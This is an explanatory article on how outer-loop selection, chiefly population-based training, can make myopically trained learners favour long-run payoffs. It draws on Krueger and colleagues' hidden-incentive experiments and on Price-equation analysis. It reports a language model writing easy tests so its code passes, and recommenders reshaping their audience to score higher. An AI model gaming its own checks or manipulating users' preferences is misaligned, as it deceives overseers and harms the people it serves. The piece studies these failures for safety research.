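# How outer-loop selection can make myopically trained learners act for the long run

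## Inner loops, outer loops and what makes a learner myopic

A news site uses a recommender, a program that picks the article at the top of each reader's page. In training, its developers score it only on how often it correctly predicts the reader's next click. That score can rise because the program gets better at predicting its current readers, or because the readership changes and becomes easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses this case to introduce a problem that can arise wherever a program's outputs affect the data it later receives.

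An example with invented numbers shows how much accuracy a program could gain by changing its audience. Suppose half the readers are sports fans, who click the sports story 90% of the time, and half are browsers, who click politics 60% of the time and sport 40%. A program that predicts sport for the fans and politics for the browsers is right 75% of the time. If it puts sport on top for everyone, its accuracy falls to 65%. But the browsers may then get bored and stop visiting, which would leave only the fans and raise accuracy to 90%, even though the program has learned nothing new about any reader.

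Whether training would teach the program this trick depends on which results the training counts. A learner is myopic if its training counts only the reward for the current step, or at most for the current short stretch of activity. A myopic recommender loses accuracy on every browser it shows sport to, and its training doesn't count the later gain, so it should keep showing them politics. But developers usually train several programs, or several versions of one, and keep the best. If they compare them after the browsers have left, the program that drove the browsers out scores highest. Selection among myopically trained programs can therefore favour behaviour that helps only later.

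### Shifts that a learner causes itself

The change in the news site's audience is an example of what Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), a change in the distribution of a learner's inputs that the learner's own behaviour causes. A crash-prediction system trained on data from summer roads also meets a shift when the snow comes, but this is not ADS because the system did not cause the snow.

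The shift takes two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes, which for the recommender is the mix of people who visit. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, and the narrower audience may then show up as an improvement in the recommender's performance. In concept shift, the audience stays but its tastes change, and so does P(y|x), the chance that a given reader x clicks a given article y. Krueger and colleagues cite the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a false news story as more accurate once they have seen it before. They presume that interest in such stories grows along with belief.

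Neither form is bad in itself. A system that warns drivers of imminent collisions is meant to make its own predictions false. The recommender differs because its developers wanted better predictions of the readers they already had, and the goal of "accuracy" leaves out that condition. They may also have had no reason to consider the difference. Supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, usually rests on the assumption that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). Under that assumption, a learner cannot change its data.

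### One-step and episodic myopia

The exact meaning of myopia comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The usual aim is to maximise the discounted sum

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where r(t) is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 every term but the first vanishes. The best policy is then the greedy one, which takes whatever action earns most right now. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define myopic optimisation this way and note that it amounts to planning over a horizon of one step.

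One-step myopia is too strict for most tasks. A chess program that earns its only reward at the end of the game would learn almost nothing at γ = 0. Developers therefore often divide the task into episodes, one game each, and count all the rewards within an episode and none beyond it. A learner with this episodic myopia can learn to sacrifice a bishop to win the game, but it should not learn to lose one game to win later ones. Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Defining Myopia* describes both kinds in one scheme. Let w(n, i) be the weight of the i-th reward in the n-th decision. One-step myopia, which Demski calls "absolute", sets w to 1 when i = n and to 0 otherwise. Episodic myopia sets w to 1 whenever n and i fall in the same episode. Ordinary discounting shrinks the weight as i moves further past n.

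The scheme also separates looking ahead from remembering. A myopic learner may use everything it has seen to predict the next click, but it gives no weight to the clicks after that.

The boundary of an episode is hard to determine because developers can call any unit an episode. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, therefore defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time over which training actively pressures a model to optimise. This span may be longer than the unit the developers had in mind. As an example, Carlsmith cites one of Krueger and colleagues' experiments, in which a supposedly myopic learner came to act across the episode boundary.

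A predictor should often be short-sighted, because its job is to get each item right, not to give up accuracy today to make tomorrow's items easier. Short sight can also make a learner safer. A shift in the data can improve only future performance, so a learner whose objective excludes future performance has no incentive to cause one. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that act over several steps. They say an agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity. An ordinary reinforcement learner has control incentives over the current and all later states and rewards, while their myopic agent has them over only the current ones. The myopic agent still needs foresight, which it gets from an overseer who rates how useful each action looks for the future without waiting to see what it leads to.

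In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that was graded on those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but so easy that almost any code passed. With myopic training, the model did not learn this, and its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

Even truly myopic training leaves two gaps. First, if putting an article on top makes people click it, the recommender can benefit from its own influence within a single step. Demski points out that absolute myopia does not prevent self-fulfilling predictions of this kind. Second, myopic training removes a reason for far-sighted behaviour but does not rule the behaviour out. Farquhar and colleagues say this about their own method and give the example of language models, which learn to predict one word-piece at a time but still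 write coherent paragraphs.

### The loop around the loop

The inner loop is the training that updates a single learner's parameters, for example by gradient descent. An outer loop is any process that compares trained learners by their results and keeps, copies, changes or discards them or their settings. The terms come from meta-learning, the use of machine learning to improve learning algorithms. The interval, T, is the number of inner-loop steps between consecutive outer-loop steps.

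The outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' main experiments is population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues developed at DeepMind and described in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). They designed it to find good hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that govern training and that gradient descent does not adjust. Krueger and colleagues' version works as follows.

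1. Many learners train in parallel for T steps, each with its own parameters and hyperparameters.
2. The outer loop measures the performance of each learner and ranks them.
3. It overwrites the lowest 20% with copies of learners from the highest 20%. The copy includes the hyperparameters and also the parameters, that is, everything the better learner has learned.
4. It changes the hyperparameters at random, leaves the parameters alone, and training resumes from step 1.

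In the original reinforcement-learning experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80 learners and scored each learner on its last ten episodes. One option for the fourth step was to multiply each hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8. A learner could be overwritten again only after one million to ten million steps of play. For machine translation, the interval was only 2,000 training steps.

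The third step matters most for myopia. The bottom fifth and the top fifth are the same size, so a learner near the top gains one copy per round on average, and its lineage (the learner and its descendants) roughly doubles each round while its members stay there. Learners are ranked by score alone, regardless of how they achieved it. Jaderberg and colleagues observed that agents that were merely lucky in exploring their environment spread quickly through the population, and they counted this as a benefit because every member then shares in the luck. A learner that scores well because it has made its own environment easier would spread in the same way.

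The outer loop can also select on a different measure from the one the inner loop optimizes. Jaderberg and colleagues designed PBT for cases where gradient descent can't directly optimize the quantity developers care about. Their translation models were trained on a standard loss, while the outer loop selected on BLEU, a score for the quality of whole translations. Results that are not part of the inner loop's loss can therefore still determine which learners survive.

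But PBT is also short-sighted, because it ranks learners on their current performance. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes how a high learning rate often improves results late in training but makes them worse in the meantime, so PBT can do worse than a good schedule set by hand. An outer loop gives a myopic learner some foresight, but how much depends on what the loop measures and when.

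Other outer loops differ from PBT in whether they pass on parameters or only settings and in how often they act, and both differences matter here.

| Outer loop | What it passes on | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | Parameters and hyperparameters | Many times within one training run |
| Random search over hyperparameters | The best finished model; nothing passes between runs | Once, at the end |
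| Hand tuning or Bayesian optimisation | Hyperparameters only | Typically once per training run, over many runs |
| Meta-learning of an optimiser | The learning rule | Repeatedly, after each stretch of inner-loop training |
| Choice among checkpoints (saved versions of a model) | All the parameters of the chosen version | Whenever a developer chooses |

In *Population based training of neural networks*, a plain-language account of the method, Jaderberg (2017) describes PBT as a hybrid of the second and third rows. It trains in parallel, like random search, and uses earlier results to steer later training, like hand tuning. Krueger and colleagues chose PBT because it gives the outer loop unusual power in two ways. It can select the parameters that cause a shift in the data, and it can do so repeatedly before training ends. A search over learning rates, by contrast, can affect a learner's habits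 only indirectly, through the training that each learning rate produces. A developer who continues training from the best of several checkpoints also selects on parameters directly, though usually far less often.

### When an incentive is present, hidden, revealed or pursued

The claim that a recommender "has an incentive" to drive readers away can mean several things, and Krueger and colleagues define a term for each.

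An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance. The news site's recommender has an incentive to change who visits as soon as some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. Whether an incentive is present depends on the task and the performance measure, not on the learning algorithm. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and experience, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A myopic recommender's training ignores how its choices affect who visits tomorrow, so the incentive to drive browsers away is present but hidden. Putting the same recommender inside PBT may reveal the incentive, because the outer loop selects on performance that reflects those later effects.

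Machine learning developers routinely hide incentives. For example, there is always an incentive to fit a model to the examples that will be used to test it, and developers hide this incentive by keeping those examples out of the training data.

Finally, an incentive is pursued if the learner performs the behaviour. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because working out which articles will drive browsers away is too hard, or because it is easier to raise accuracy by changing what individual readers like. Negative results are therefore hard to interpret, since a recommender that does not change its audience may be facing a hidden incentive or may be too weak to exploit a revealed one. Krueger and colleagues so designed their tests to be simple enough that any revealed incentive should show up in behaviour, and in these tests PBT led myopic learners to give up immediate reward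 for later reward.

Hiding an incentive to change people's preferences is also different from giving the learner an incentive to preserve them. Krueger and colleagues generally prefer hiding the incentive, because readers also change their minds for good reasons, and a recommender that worked to prevent this would also be undesirable. They worry about developers hiding an incentive by accident. Developers who do not know that the incentive exists, or which property of their algorithm hides it, can reveal it to the learner by changing something that seems unrelated, such as how they tune the learning rate.

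### Origins, and a neighbouring field

Krueger and colleagues began this work in the spring of 2018. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, 2019), a first version, appeared at a workshop on safe machine learning at the 2019 ICLR conference, with Shane Legg of DeepMind as a fourth author. A reading group in Cambridge discussed the paper on 8 May, and its notice on Talks.cam (2019) gives a more everyday example than the news site. A program must predict when somebody will want coffee. It learns that the person drinks coffee in the morning, so it wakes them when they try to sleep in. The full paper, which added the term ADS, followed in September 2020.

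By then a separate group, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), had published a closely related idea in *Performative Prediction*, which studies models whose deployment changes the outcomes they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field that has grown from that paper. One of its examples is a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road jams. The field's central object is the distribution map D(θ), the data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ). It is performatively optimal if its loss on D(θ) is lower than any other model's loss on the data that results from deploying that other model.

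ADS is the broader notion, since it also covers learners that act without predicting anything. Researchers who study performative prediction look for models that do well once the data has reacted to them, whereas Krueger and colleagues ask whether training will teach a learner to exploit the reaction. On the invented news site, showing politics to the browsers is stable, because it keeps the audience as it is and no other policy predicts that audience better. But driving the browsers out is optimal, because it lowers the error rate from 25% to 10%. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that finding such an optimum requires comparing models, each on the data it has produced. PBT makes the same kind of comparison when every learner has its own copy of the environment.

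## Theory: when selection on results favours actions that pay off later

Krueger and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma to study how an outer loop can undo myopic training. In the ordinary game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, a learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
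|---|---|---|
| **Defected at the last step** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated at the last step** | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point at the next step. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The learner cannot see its last move, so its whole policy is a single number, its cooperation probability q. Its expected reward is

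r = q(last step) − ½·q(now) − ½

An inner loop with γ = 0 adjusts the current move while the last one stays fixed. Raising q(now) by 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.05, so training pushes the learner towards defection. An outer loop compares whole learners. If a learner's policy has barely changed since the last step, both q's in the formula are effectively the same and the reward is (q − 1)/2. A learner whose q is higher by 0.1 then scores 0.05 more, so the outer loop favours cooperation, even though it uses the same reward measured at the same step.

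### The conditions

Which push wins depends on the set-up. Selection favours an action that pays off later when four things are true:

1. The action changes something in the environment, and the change lasts until the outer loop measures results.
2. The benefit goes to the learner that paid for it, or to that learner's copies, and not equally to its rivals.
3. The outer loop copies whatever produced the action.
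4. The outer loop acts before the inner loop has trained the action away.

If the learners also differ to begin with, those that accept the immediate loss score higher when the outer loop measures them and leave more copies. None of them has to plan. The learner in the game has one parameter and no representation of the next step.

Many training set-ups fail the first condition. A trading program that learns from recorded prices cannot move those prices, and a program that plays a fresh game in each episode starts from the same position regardless of how it played the last one. In the self-prisoner's dilemma, an action's effect lasts exactly one step. On the news site from the previous section, it lasts much longer because readers who have left tend to stay away.

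Outer loops differ most on the third condition. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes learning algorithms with the mathematics of natural selection and distinguishes heritable from nonheritable learning. Learning in PBT is heritable because PBT copies the trained parameters. In nonheritable learning, the outer loop passes on only what a learner started with, such as its initial weights or learning rate.

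Learning that isn't inherited can shape what evolves. Frank gives a simplified version of a model by Hinton and Nowlan in which each individual inherits a string of 20 bits and only one string succeeds. A random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of being the right one, so selection alone would almost never find it. But if individuals can try random changes during their lives, those that start close to the target hit it more often and leave more offspring. The offspring inherit the starting string without the changes, and the population's inherited strings still move towards the target.

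In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning leads towards the successful trait, whereas in the self-prisoner's dilemma it leads away from cooperation. An outer loop that passes on only settings is therefore less able to select for cooperation in the dilemma. It could still favour low learning rates, because a learner that happens to start out cooperative stays cooperative for longer if it learns slowly.

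### Who gets the benefit

The second condition settled an argument on the forum LessWrong in 2019. In *Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019), Abram Demski asked why learning so often produces systems that don't use some of the ways they could raise their score. Suppose a neural network could make the next question much easier by answering the current one slightly worse. When the easy question arrives, gradient descent strengthens every part of the network that helps to answer it, including parts that did nothing to make it easy, which Demski calls parasites. Only the part that made the question easier is penalised for the earlier, worse answer, but it shares the later strengthening with the parasites. It therefore tends to lose influence to parts that don't sacrifice the current answer.

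Demski makes the same argument about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and past accuracy. A leading hypothesis might influence the output in ways that make later data easier to predict. A minor hypothesis that predicts the easier data equally well, without having sacrificed accuracy to bring it about, will gain weight until the leading hypothesis has too little to continue the manipulation.

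A commenter suggested that evolutionary algorithms, which breed a population of models and keep the fittest, behave differently. Over a long enough run, a parameter value that lowers future losses might be more likely to survive than one that lowers only the current loss. Demski doubted that the effect would last, since the value could mutate away towards the end. The commenter replied that this becomes less likely the more bits have to change to make a model fully myopic, and that far-sighted models might also be a safety concern even if they appear only partway through the run.

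The commenter restated the argument with a concrete case under *Defining Myopia*. At step 1 the labels are random, so no model can beat chance. Models with a large value of one parameter, θ8, make predictions at step 1 that cause the examples at step 2 to be more predictable. The parameter does not help a model predict those examples, so gradient descent does not favour raising it. In an evolving population, the commenter argued, models with a large θ8 would do better at step 2, so the average θ8 would rise.

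Demski asked why those models would do better than the others, and pictured a population that averages its members' predictions and learns from a single stream of examples. If many members have a large θ8, step 2 becomes easier for every member, including those with a small θ8, so the share of models with a large θ8 does not grow. The commenter agreed, explained that the idea came from a theoretical training algorithm and did not apply to many evolutionary ones, and marked the earlier comments as incorrect.

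The commenter was right to withdraw the conclusion for a population that shares one stream of data. But Demski's reply depends on that sharing, which PBT does not require. In Krueger and colleagues' basic set-up, every learner acts in its own copy of the environment, so a learner that cooperates improves its own next step but not its rivals'. If each model in the θ8 example had its own stream of examples, the models with a large θ8 would face easier questions than their rivals at step 2, and the commenter's original conclusion would hold as long as the outer loop selected on that step.

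Evolutionary biology has a rule for cases between fully shared and fully private benefits. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, restates Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours a costly helpful trait when

−c + b·r > 0

Here c is the fitness an individual loses through its own trait, and b is the fitness it gains from its partner's trait. The relatedness r measures how closely the partner's trait tracks the individual's own. In the self-prisoner's dilemma, the partner is whichever policy acted one step earlier in the same environment. There c is 1/2 and b is 1, so selection favours cooperation when r is above 1/2. This threshold is only a guide, because it treats reward as fitness, while PBT copies by rank. When a learner has a private copy of the environment, r is close to 1, because the partner is the same learner one step earlier. In Demski's pooled population,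 r is 0, because every member meets the same conditions whatever its own trait. Krueger and colleagues' countermeasure, context swapping, breaks the link between a learner and the policy that acted before it.

Real products can resemble either case. A news site that tests two recommenders on the same pool of readers is close to Demski's case, because when one version drives readers away, the other loses them too. A site that permanently assigns each reader to one version is close to private copies, because each version shapes its own audience.

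### The Price equation

We can compare the effects of selection and learning by splitting the change in a population's average into a part due to each. In the early 1970s, George Price published an equation that does this. For PBT, let wᵢ be the number of copies of learner i after the outer-loop step, counting the learner itself. Then wᵢ is 2 for a learner in the top fifth, 0 for one in the bottom fifth and 1 for the rest, so the average of w is 1. Let qᵢ be the learner's cooperation probability at the start of the interval, and Δqᵢ the change that training makes to it before the outer loop acts.

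The new average cooperation is the average of wᵢ(qᵢ + Δqᵢ). Subtracting the old average leaves E(wq) − E(q) + E(wΔq), where E stands for an average over the learners. Because E(w) = 1, the first two terms equal E(wq) − E(w)E(q), which is the covariance of w and q. The result is the Price equation:

Δq̄ = Cov(w, q) + E(w·Δq)

The first term is the outer loop's contribution, which is positive when more cooperative learners leave more copies. The second is the inner loop's contribution, the average change in cooperation within learners, weighted by how many copies each learner leaves. In the self-prisoner's dilemma the second term is negative, so average cooperation rises only when the first term is large enough to outweigh it.

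The equation predicts nothing by itself because, as Gardner stresses, it is an identity, true by definition of its terms. Gardner reports that some critics liken it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side, and replies that this is exactly what someone new to the game has to learn. For PBT, the equation identifies two quantities to measure: how closely copying tracks cooperation, and how much training changes cooperation in one interval.

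The covariance equals the variance of q multiplied by the slope of a straight-line fit of w on q. If every learner has the same q, the variance is zero and selection has no effect, while the inner loop keeps pushing learners towards defection. A fully cooperative population therefore stays cooperative only if some learners drift towards defection sooner than others and the outer loop replaces them in time. Such differences are likely because gradient estimates from small samples are noisy.

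The interval between outer-loop steps also matters. Frank writes the inner loop's contribution as a sum over all the updates in that interval, so a longer interval adds more inner-loop updates but still includes only one round of selection.

Slow selection on results, which people often regard as a safeguard, is one only if it measures the results that developers care about. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as a fast inner process that may be misguided, held in check by a slow outer process based on real outcomes, such as bankruptcy for firms or death for animals. In the self-prisoner's dilemma, however, the developers want the myopic behaviour that the inner loop trains, and the outer loop undoes it.

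### An illustration with 100 learners

The numbers below illustrate how large the two terms can be. They use Krueger and colleagues' payoffs with an invented population of 100 learners, each in its own environment. Half have q = 0.9 and half have q = 0.1. The outer loop looks at the reward from a single step, then overwrites the bottom 20 learners with the top 20. If each learner's last move came from its current policy, the expected numbers are:

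| Last move, then current move | Reward | Learners with q = 0.9 | Learners with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, defect | 1/2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Defect, defect | −1/2 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | −1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The top 20 consist of the 9 learners with a reward of 1/2 and 11 of the 41 learners with a reward of 0. On average, 15.4 of these 20 are cooperative. The bottom 20 mirror this, with an average of 4.6 cooperative learners. Overwriting the bottom 20 with the top 20 raises the number of cooperative learners from 50 to 60.7, or about 61%. Average cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.586, so the covariance term is about 0.086.

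The highest scores go to learners that defect just after cooperating, and both types do that equally often. An outer loop that copied only the top 9 learners over the bottom 9 would, on average, leave the mix unchanged. Cooperation's advantage comes from the next group down, where steady cooperators earn 0 and steady defectors earn −1/2. If the outer loop repeated the 20% rule with no training in between, and let each copy play at least once in its new environment before the next ranking, the cooperative share would pass 90% after four rounds.

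Now add the inner loop. Krueger and colleagues' learners use REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that makes an action more or less likely according to the reward that follows it. The adjustable parameter is the log-odds of the two moves. With γ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the expected change in the log-odds of cooperating is

−0.1 × ½ × q(1 − q)

per step. At q = 0.9 this is only −0.0045, which lowers q by about 0.0004. The decline speeds up as q approaches 0.5, where the learner tries both moves equally often. Going from 0.9 to 0.5 takes (2 ln 9 + 9 − 1/9)/0.05 steps, or about 270.

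The Price equation lets us compare the effects of both loops on the same scale. The next table shows the first round for three intervals, with training before ranking.

| Interval (steps) | Selection, Cov(w, q) | Learning, E(w·Δq) | Change in average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.086 | −0.004 | +0.082 |
| 100 | +0.077 | −0.049 | +0.028 |
| 200 | +0.048 | −0.140 | −0.092 |

When selection happens every 10 steps, it is about twenty times as strong as learning, and the two balance at an interval of around 130 steps. At 200 steps, the cooperative learners have already fallen to q = 0.69 when the outer loop ranks them, so selection is weaker and must reverse a larger drop. A higher learning rate shifts the balance towards learning because q falls proportionally faster. The fall from 0.9 to 0.5 takes about 2,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and about 27 at a rate of 1. PBT also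 tunes the learning rate, so it can spread low learning rates along with cooperation, which makes the cooperation last longer.

The example makes selection easier because half the learners are cooperative from the start. If all 100 began near q = 0.1, the outer loop would have few differences to select on. The calculation also uses the average update, while real REINFORCE updates vary a lot from step to step.

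### Two routes to the same behaviour

Krueger and colleagues propose that PBT reveals the incentive to cooperate in two ways. The outer loop may evaluate learners over a longer period than the inner loop does, or it may pick up a correlation between a learner's current policy and the learner's state. Both mechanisms can operate at once, but they respond differently to changes in the set-up.

The effect of a longer window is easiest to see when the outer loop sums all rewards over an interval of T steps from a given starting state. Each cooperative move lowers the total by 1/2, and each one except the last also adds 1 before the interval ends. The part of the expected total that depends on q is therefore q(T/2 − 1). With T = 1 this is −q/2, so defection does best. With T = 2 the two effects cancel. When T is at least 3, more cooperation raises the expected total, even without any link between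 the learner and its starting state.

In the self-prisoner's dilemma tests, PBT scores only the last step of each T-step interval. If T is at least 2, the reward at that step already includes the benefit of the move before it. With T = 1, the outer loop acts after every step, so the benefit of a move always arrives in the next interval. A longer window therefore cannot explain cooperation when T = 1, but the correlation between a learner's current and earlier actions can. A learner that tends to cooperate now probably cooperated at the last step too, so it tends to be in the better state when the outer loop scores it.

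Krueger and colleagues work through a case with T = 1, no inner loop and five learners that always cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 because it cooperated on the previous step, and the outer loop copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because it inherits the environment of a learner that cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2 because it defected on the previous step. The outer loop then copies the second defector over the first, which changes nothing because both defect.

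The payoffs imply that defection dies out, although Krueger and colleagues write that the cycle repeats from here. At the third step, both defectors suffer from their own earlier defection and earn −1/2, while the three cooperators earn 0. A cooperator therefore replaces one of the defectors. This new cooperator starts in a bad state and earns −1 at the fourth step, so another cooperator replaces it, which again leaves the mix unchanged. At the fifth step, the remaining defector has the lowest score, and a cooperator replaces it too. A defector benefits only once in each environment from the good state that a cooperator leaves behind.

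The case also shows that copying briefly weakens the correlation. The outer loop copies a policy but leaves the environment unchanged, so a new copy's first reward depends on the learner it replaced. This hardly matters when intervals are long, but when T = 1 it affects a fifth of the population at every step.

Demski's comments under *Defining Myopia* help explain why such a crude method of assigning credit can work. When a learning system has taken many actions and received many pieces of feedback, it is unclear which action caused which result. Demski describes the naive solution of crediting each result to whatever code was running when the result arrived, and calls this a myopic assumption. PBT makes the same assumption when it credits a learner with its latest reward. But if the same policy has been running in the same place for a while, the current code is nearly the same as the code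 that caused the result, so the credit still goes to the right learner.

The two routes therefore call for different precautions. Scoring each learner on only one step may not keep an outer loop myopic, because it removes the sum over later rewards but leaves the correlation. In the 100-learner example, one step's reward is enough to favour cooperation. Krueger and colleagues ran a separate control experiment for each route, using one algorithm with a longer window and another that exploits the correlation without any outer loop.

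### Outer and inner alignment failures

Far-sighted behaviour can also arise without selection by an outer loop, and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, classifies the two cases differently. If developers use population-based training (PBT) and it rewards performance across episodes, he counts the resulting non-myopia as an outer alignment failure, meaning that the training process as a whole rewarded behaviour the developers did not want. If a model becomes non-myopic under ordinary training with no such outer loop, he counts it as an inner alignment failure, meaning that the model adopted a goal that happened to score well but was not the one training rewarded.

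The second case relies on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some solutions more readily than others that score equally well. A goal with no time limit may be simpler to represent than one that stops at the end of an episode. Hubinger finds this plausible for reinforcement learning in particular. A typical agent learns to discount rewards step by step within an episode, which ends at a hard boundary set by the developers. If the agent's actions can affect later episodes, it may naturally generalise by discounting in the same way past the boundary.

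One objection is that gradient descent would correct this. Any parameters that control how far ahead a model looks should drift towards shorter horizons whenever looking further reduces reward in the current episode. Demski argues similarly in the comments on *Partial Agency* that if training penalises strategic manipulation, manipulators eventually lose, although they may be common for a while if they are simpler to find. But both arguments depend on there being a penalty. A model that takes later episodes into account but never gives up reward in the current one gets the same score as a myopic model, so gradient descent gets no signal to change it.

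The two kinds of failure need different remedies. When PBT is the cause, developers can change what the outer loop measures, how often it acts or whether learners keep their own environments. These changes would not remove a long-term goal that came from inductive bias. The two causes can also combine. Inductive bias may produce the first few far-sighted learners, and an outer loop may then multiply them.

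## Unit tests: population-based training reverses the behaviour of myopic learners

Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of an outer loop in two very small environments, which they call unit tests after the short checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. In each environment, a learner can accept slightly worse performance now to make its next step easier. A learner trained only on the current step should never do this, and it fails the test if it does. One environment is a prediction problem, and the other is the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. Krueger and colleagues had already presented a simple environment of this kind at the 2019 workshop.

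### Predicting two numbers

In the supervised test, the learner receives no inputs. At every step it predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers come from normal distributions with a mean of zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ is σ² in state 1 and zero in state 0. The learner can't see the state, but its prediction for y₂ sets the next one, which is 0 if the prediction is more than 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

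A prediction of m for a number with mean zero and variance v has an expected squared error of v + m². Predicting 0 for both numbers therefore minimises the expected error at the current step, whatever the state. Raising the prediction for y₂ from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current error and reduces the error at the next step by σ². A learner that does this at every step has an expected error of about 1.25, compared with 1 + σ² for a learner that always predicts 0, so it has a lower long-run error if σ² is above 0.25.

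Gradient descent pulls the prediction for y₂ back towards 0, because the current loss includes the extra 0.25 but not the later saving. PBT can favour accepting the extra loss, but only in learners that already predict above 0.5. A prediction of 0.4 adds 0.16 to the error without changing the state, so selection also works against any prediction between 0 and 0.5. Some learner therefore has to land above 0.5 by chance before PBT can copy it. The prisoner's dilemma has no such barrier, since every small rise in cooperation earns a little more at the next step.

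How often that happens depends heavily on the learning rate, which Krueger and colleagues report inconsistently. They give the plain learner a rate of 0.001 when describing the test, but in the results section they say that all experiments start with rates between 0.01 and 1. If the learner updates on one example at a time, its prediction for y₂ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of √(η/(1 − η)), where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.001 the standard deviation is about 0.03, so the prediction almost never reaches the threshold of 0.5. At η = 0.1 it is 0.33, and the prediction is above 0.5 about 7% of the time by chance.

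A high learning rate also makes the sacrifice harder to keep up. A learner that starts by predicting 1 for y₂ drops below 0.5 after about 350 steps at a rate of 0.001, but after only four at 0.1. The outer loop therefore has few chances to find the behaviour at the low rate but plenty of time to spread it, whereas at the high rate it has many chances but little time.

PBT ranks the learners by their loss on the last step of each interval, which is noisy. If σ² = 1, the expected loss is 1.25 for a learner that makes the sacrifice and 2 for one that doesn't, but the random draw of y₂ typically changes a single learner's loss by more than that difference. Selection can still work because it acts on many learners over many rounds.

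### The prisoner's dilemma with a one-number policy

In the reinforcement-learning test, the policy is a single number, θ, which a logistic function turns into the probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues draw θ from a standard normal distribution, so about two-thirds of learners start with a cooperation probability q between 0.27 and 0.73. A coin toss supplies the "previous move" for the first step. The inner loop is REINFORCE with γ = 0. Learning rates start between 0.01 and 1, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and PBT then tunes them. PBT ranks learners by their reward on the last step of each interval.

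The long-run average reward of a learner with a fixed q follows from the four payoffs in the previous section, each weighted by how often that pair of moves occurs:

q²·0 + q(1 − q)·½ + (1 − q)q·(−1) + (1 − q)²·(−½) = (q − 1)/2

The slope of this average, +½, is equal and opposite to the slope of the immediate reward, −½.

The long-run average payoff is −p/2, where p = 1 − q is the chance of defecting, but a forum review of the experiment gives it as −p². For a learner that always defects, −p² would be −1 per step, while the payoff table gives −½. The error changes how strong selection should be, because the gain from extra cooperation is the same at every level of q, whereas under −p² it would shrink to zero as defection became rare.

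Krueger and colleagues also varied β, the amount by which cooperating changes the current reward. Cooperating also adds 1 to the next reward, and the long-run average reward is q(1 + β) − ½. The main experiments use β = −½. At β = 0, cooperating leaves the current reward unchanged, and at positive values it increases it. They used these easier versions as baselines to help distinguish a real bias towards later reward from randomness or poor optimisation. They label every negative β "incentive-opposed", but immediate and long-run reward conflict only when β is between −1 and 0. Below −1, cooperating lowers the long-run average too.

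### Results with and without the outer loop

Plain learners almost always passed both tests. When Krueger and colleagues put PBT around the same inner loop and kept the same reward, large populations often failed. In the prisoner's dilemma, failure means that learners cooperate more often than they defect, so PBT reversed the outcome of training rather than just slowing the drift towards defection.

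Failures were more common with short intervals and with large populations. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma, and PBT produced cooperation only when the interval was short and the population was large enough. Short intervals give the outer loop more rounds of copying for the same amount of training. They suggest that large populations are more likely to contain outliers that do exceptionally well by acting for later steps, which PBT then keeps and copies.

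Population size affects the chance that some learners start with a high q. With θ drawn from a standard normal distribution, about 1.4% of learners begin with q above 0.9. A population of 1,000 would contain about 14 such learners and a population of 100 one or two, while a population of 10 would have none about 87% of the time. Small populations also lose variety sooner, because the top fifth of ten learners is only two.

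The result for short intervals seems to conflict with other researchers' findings on PBT. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) studied the choice of interval on simulated control tasks. They argue that frequent selection makes PBT greedy, so that it favours learners that do well early and discards those that would have done better with more training. They address this by running several sub-populations with different intervals and letting learners migrate between them.

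Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of long run. For Doulazmi and colleagues, the long run is the rest of a learner's training, and slow starters can't catch up within a short interval. In the unit tests, the long run is the next step in the environment, so the benefits of a learner's earlier actions show up in its score almost immediately, even when the interval is short.

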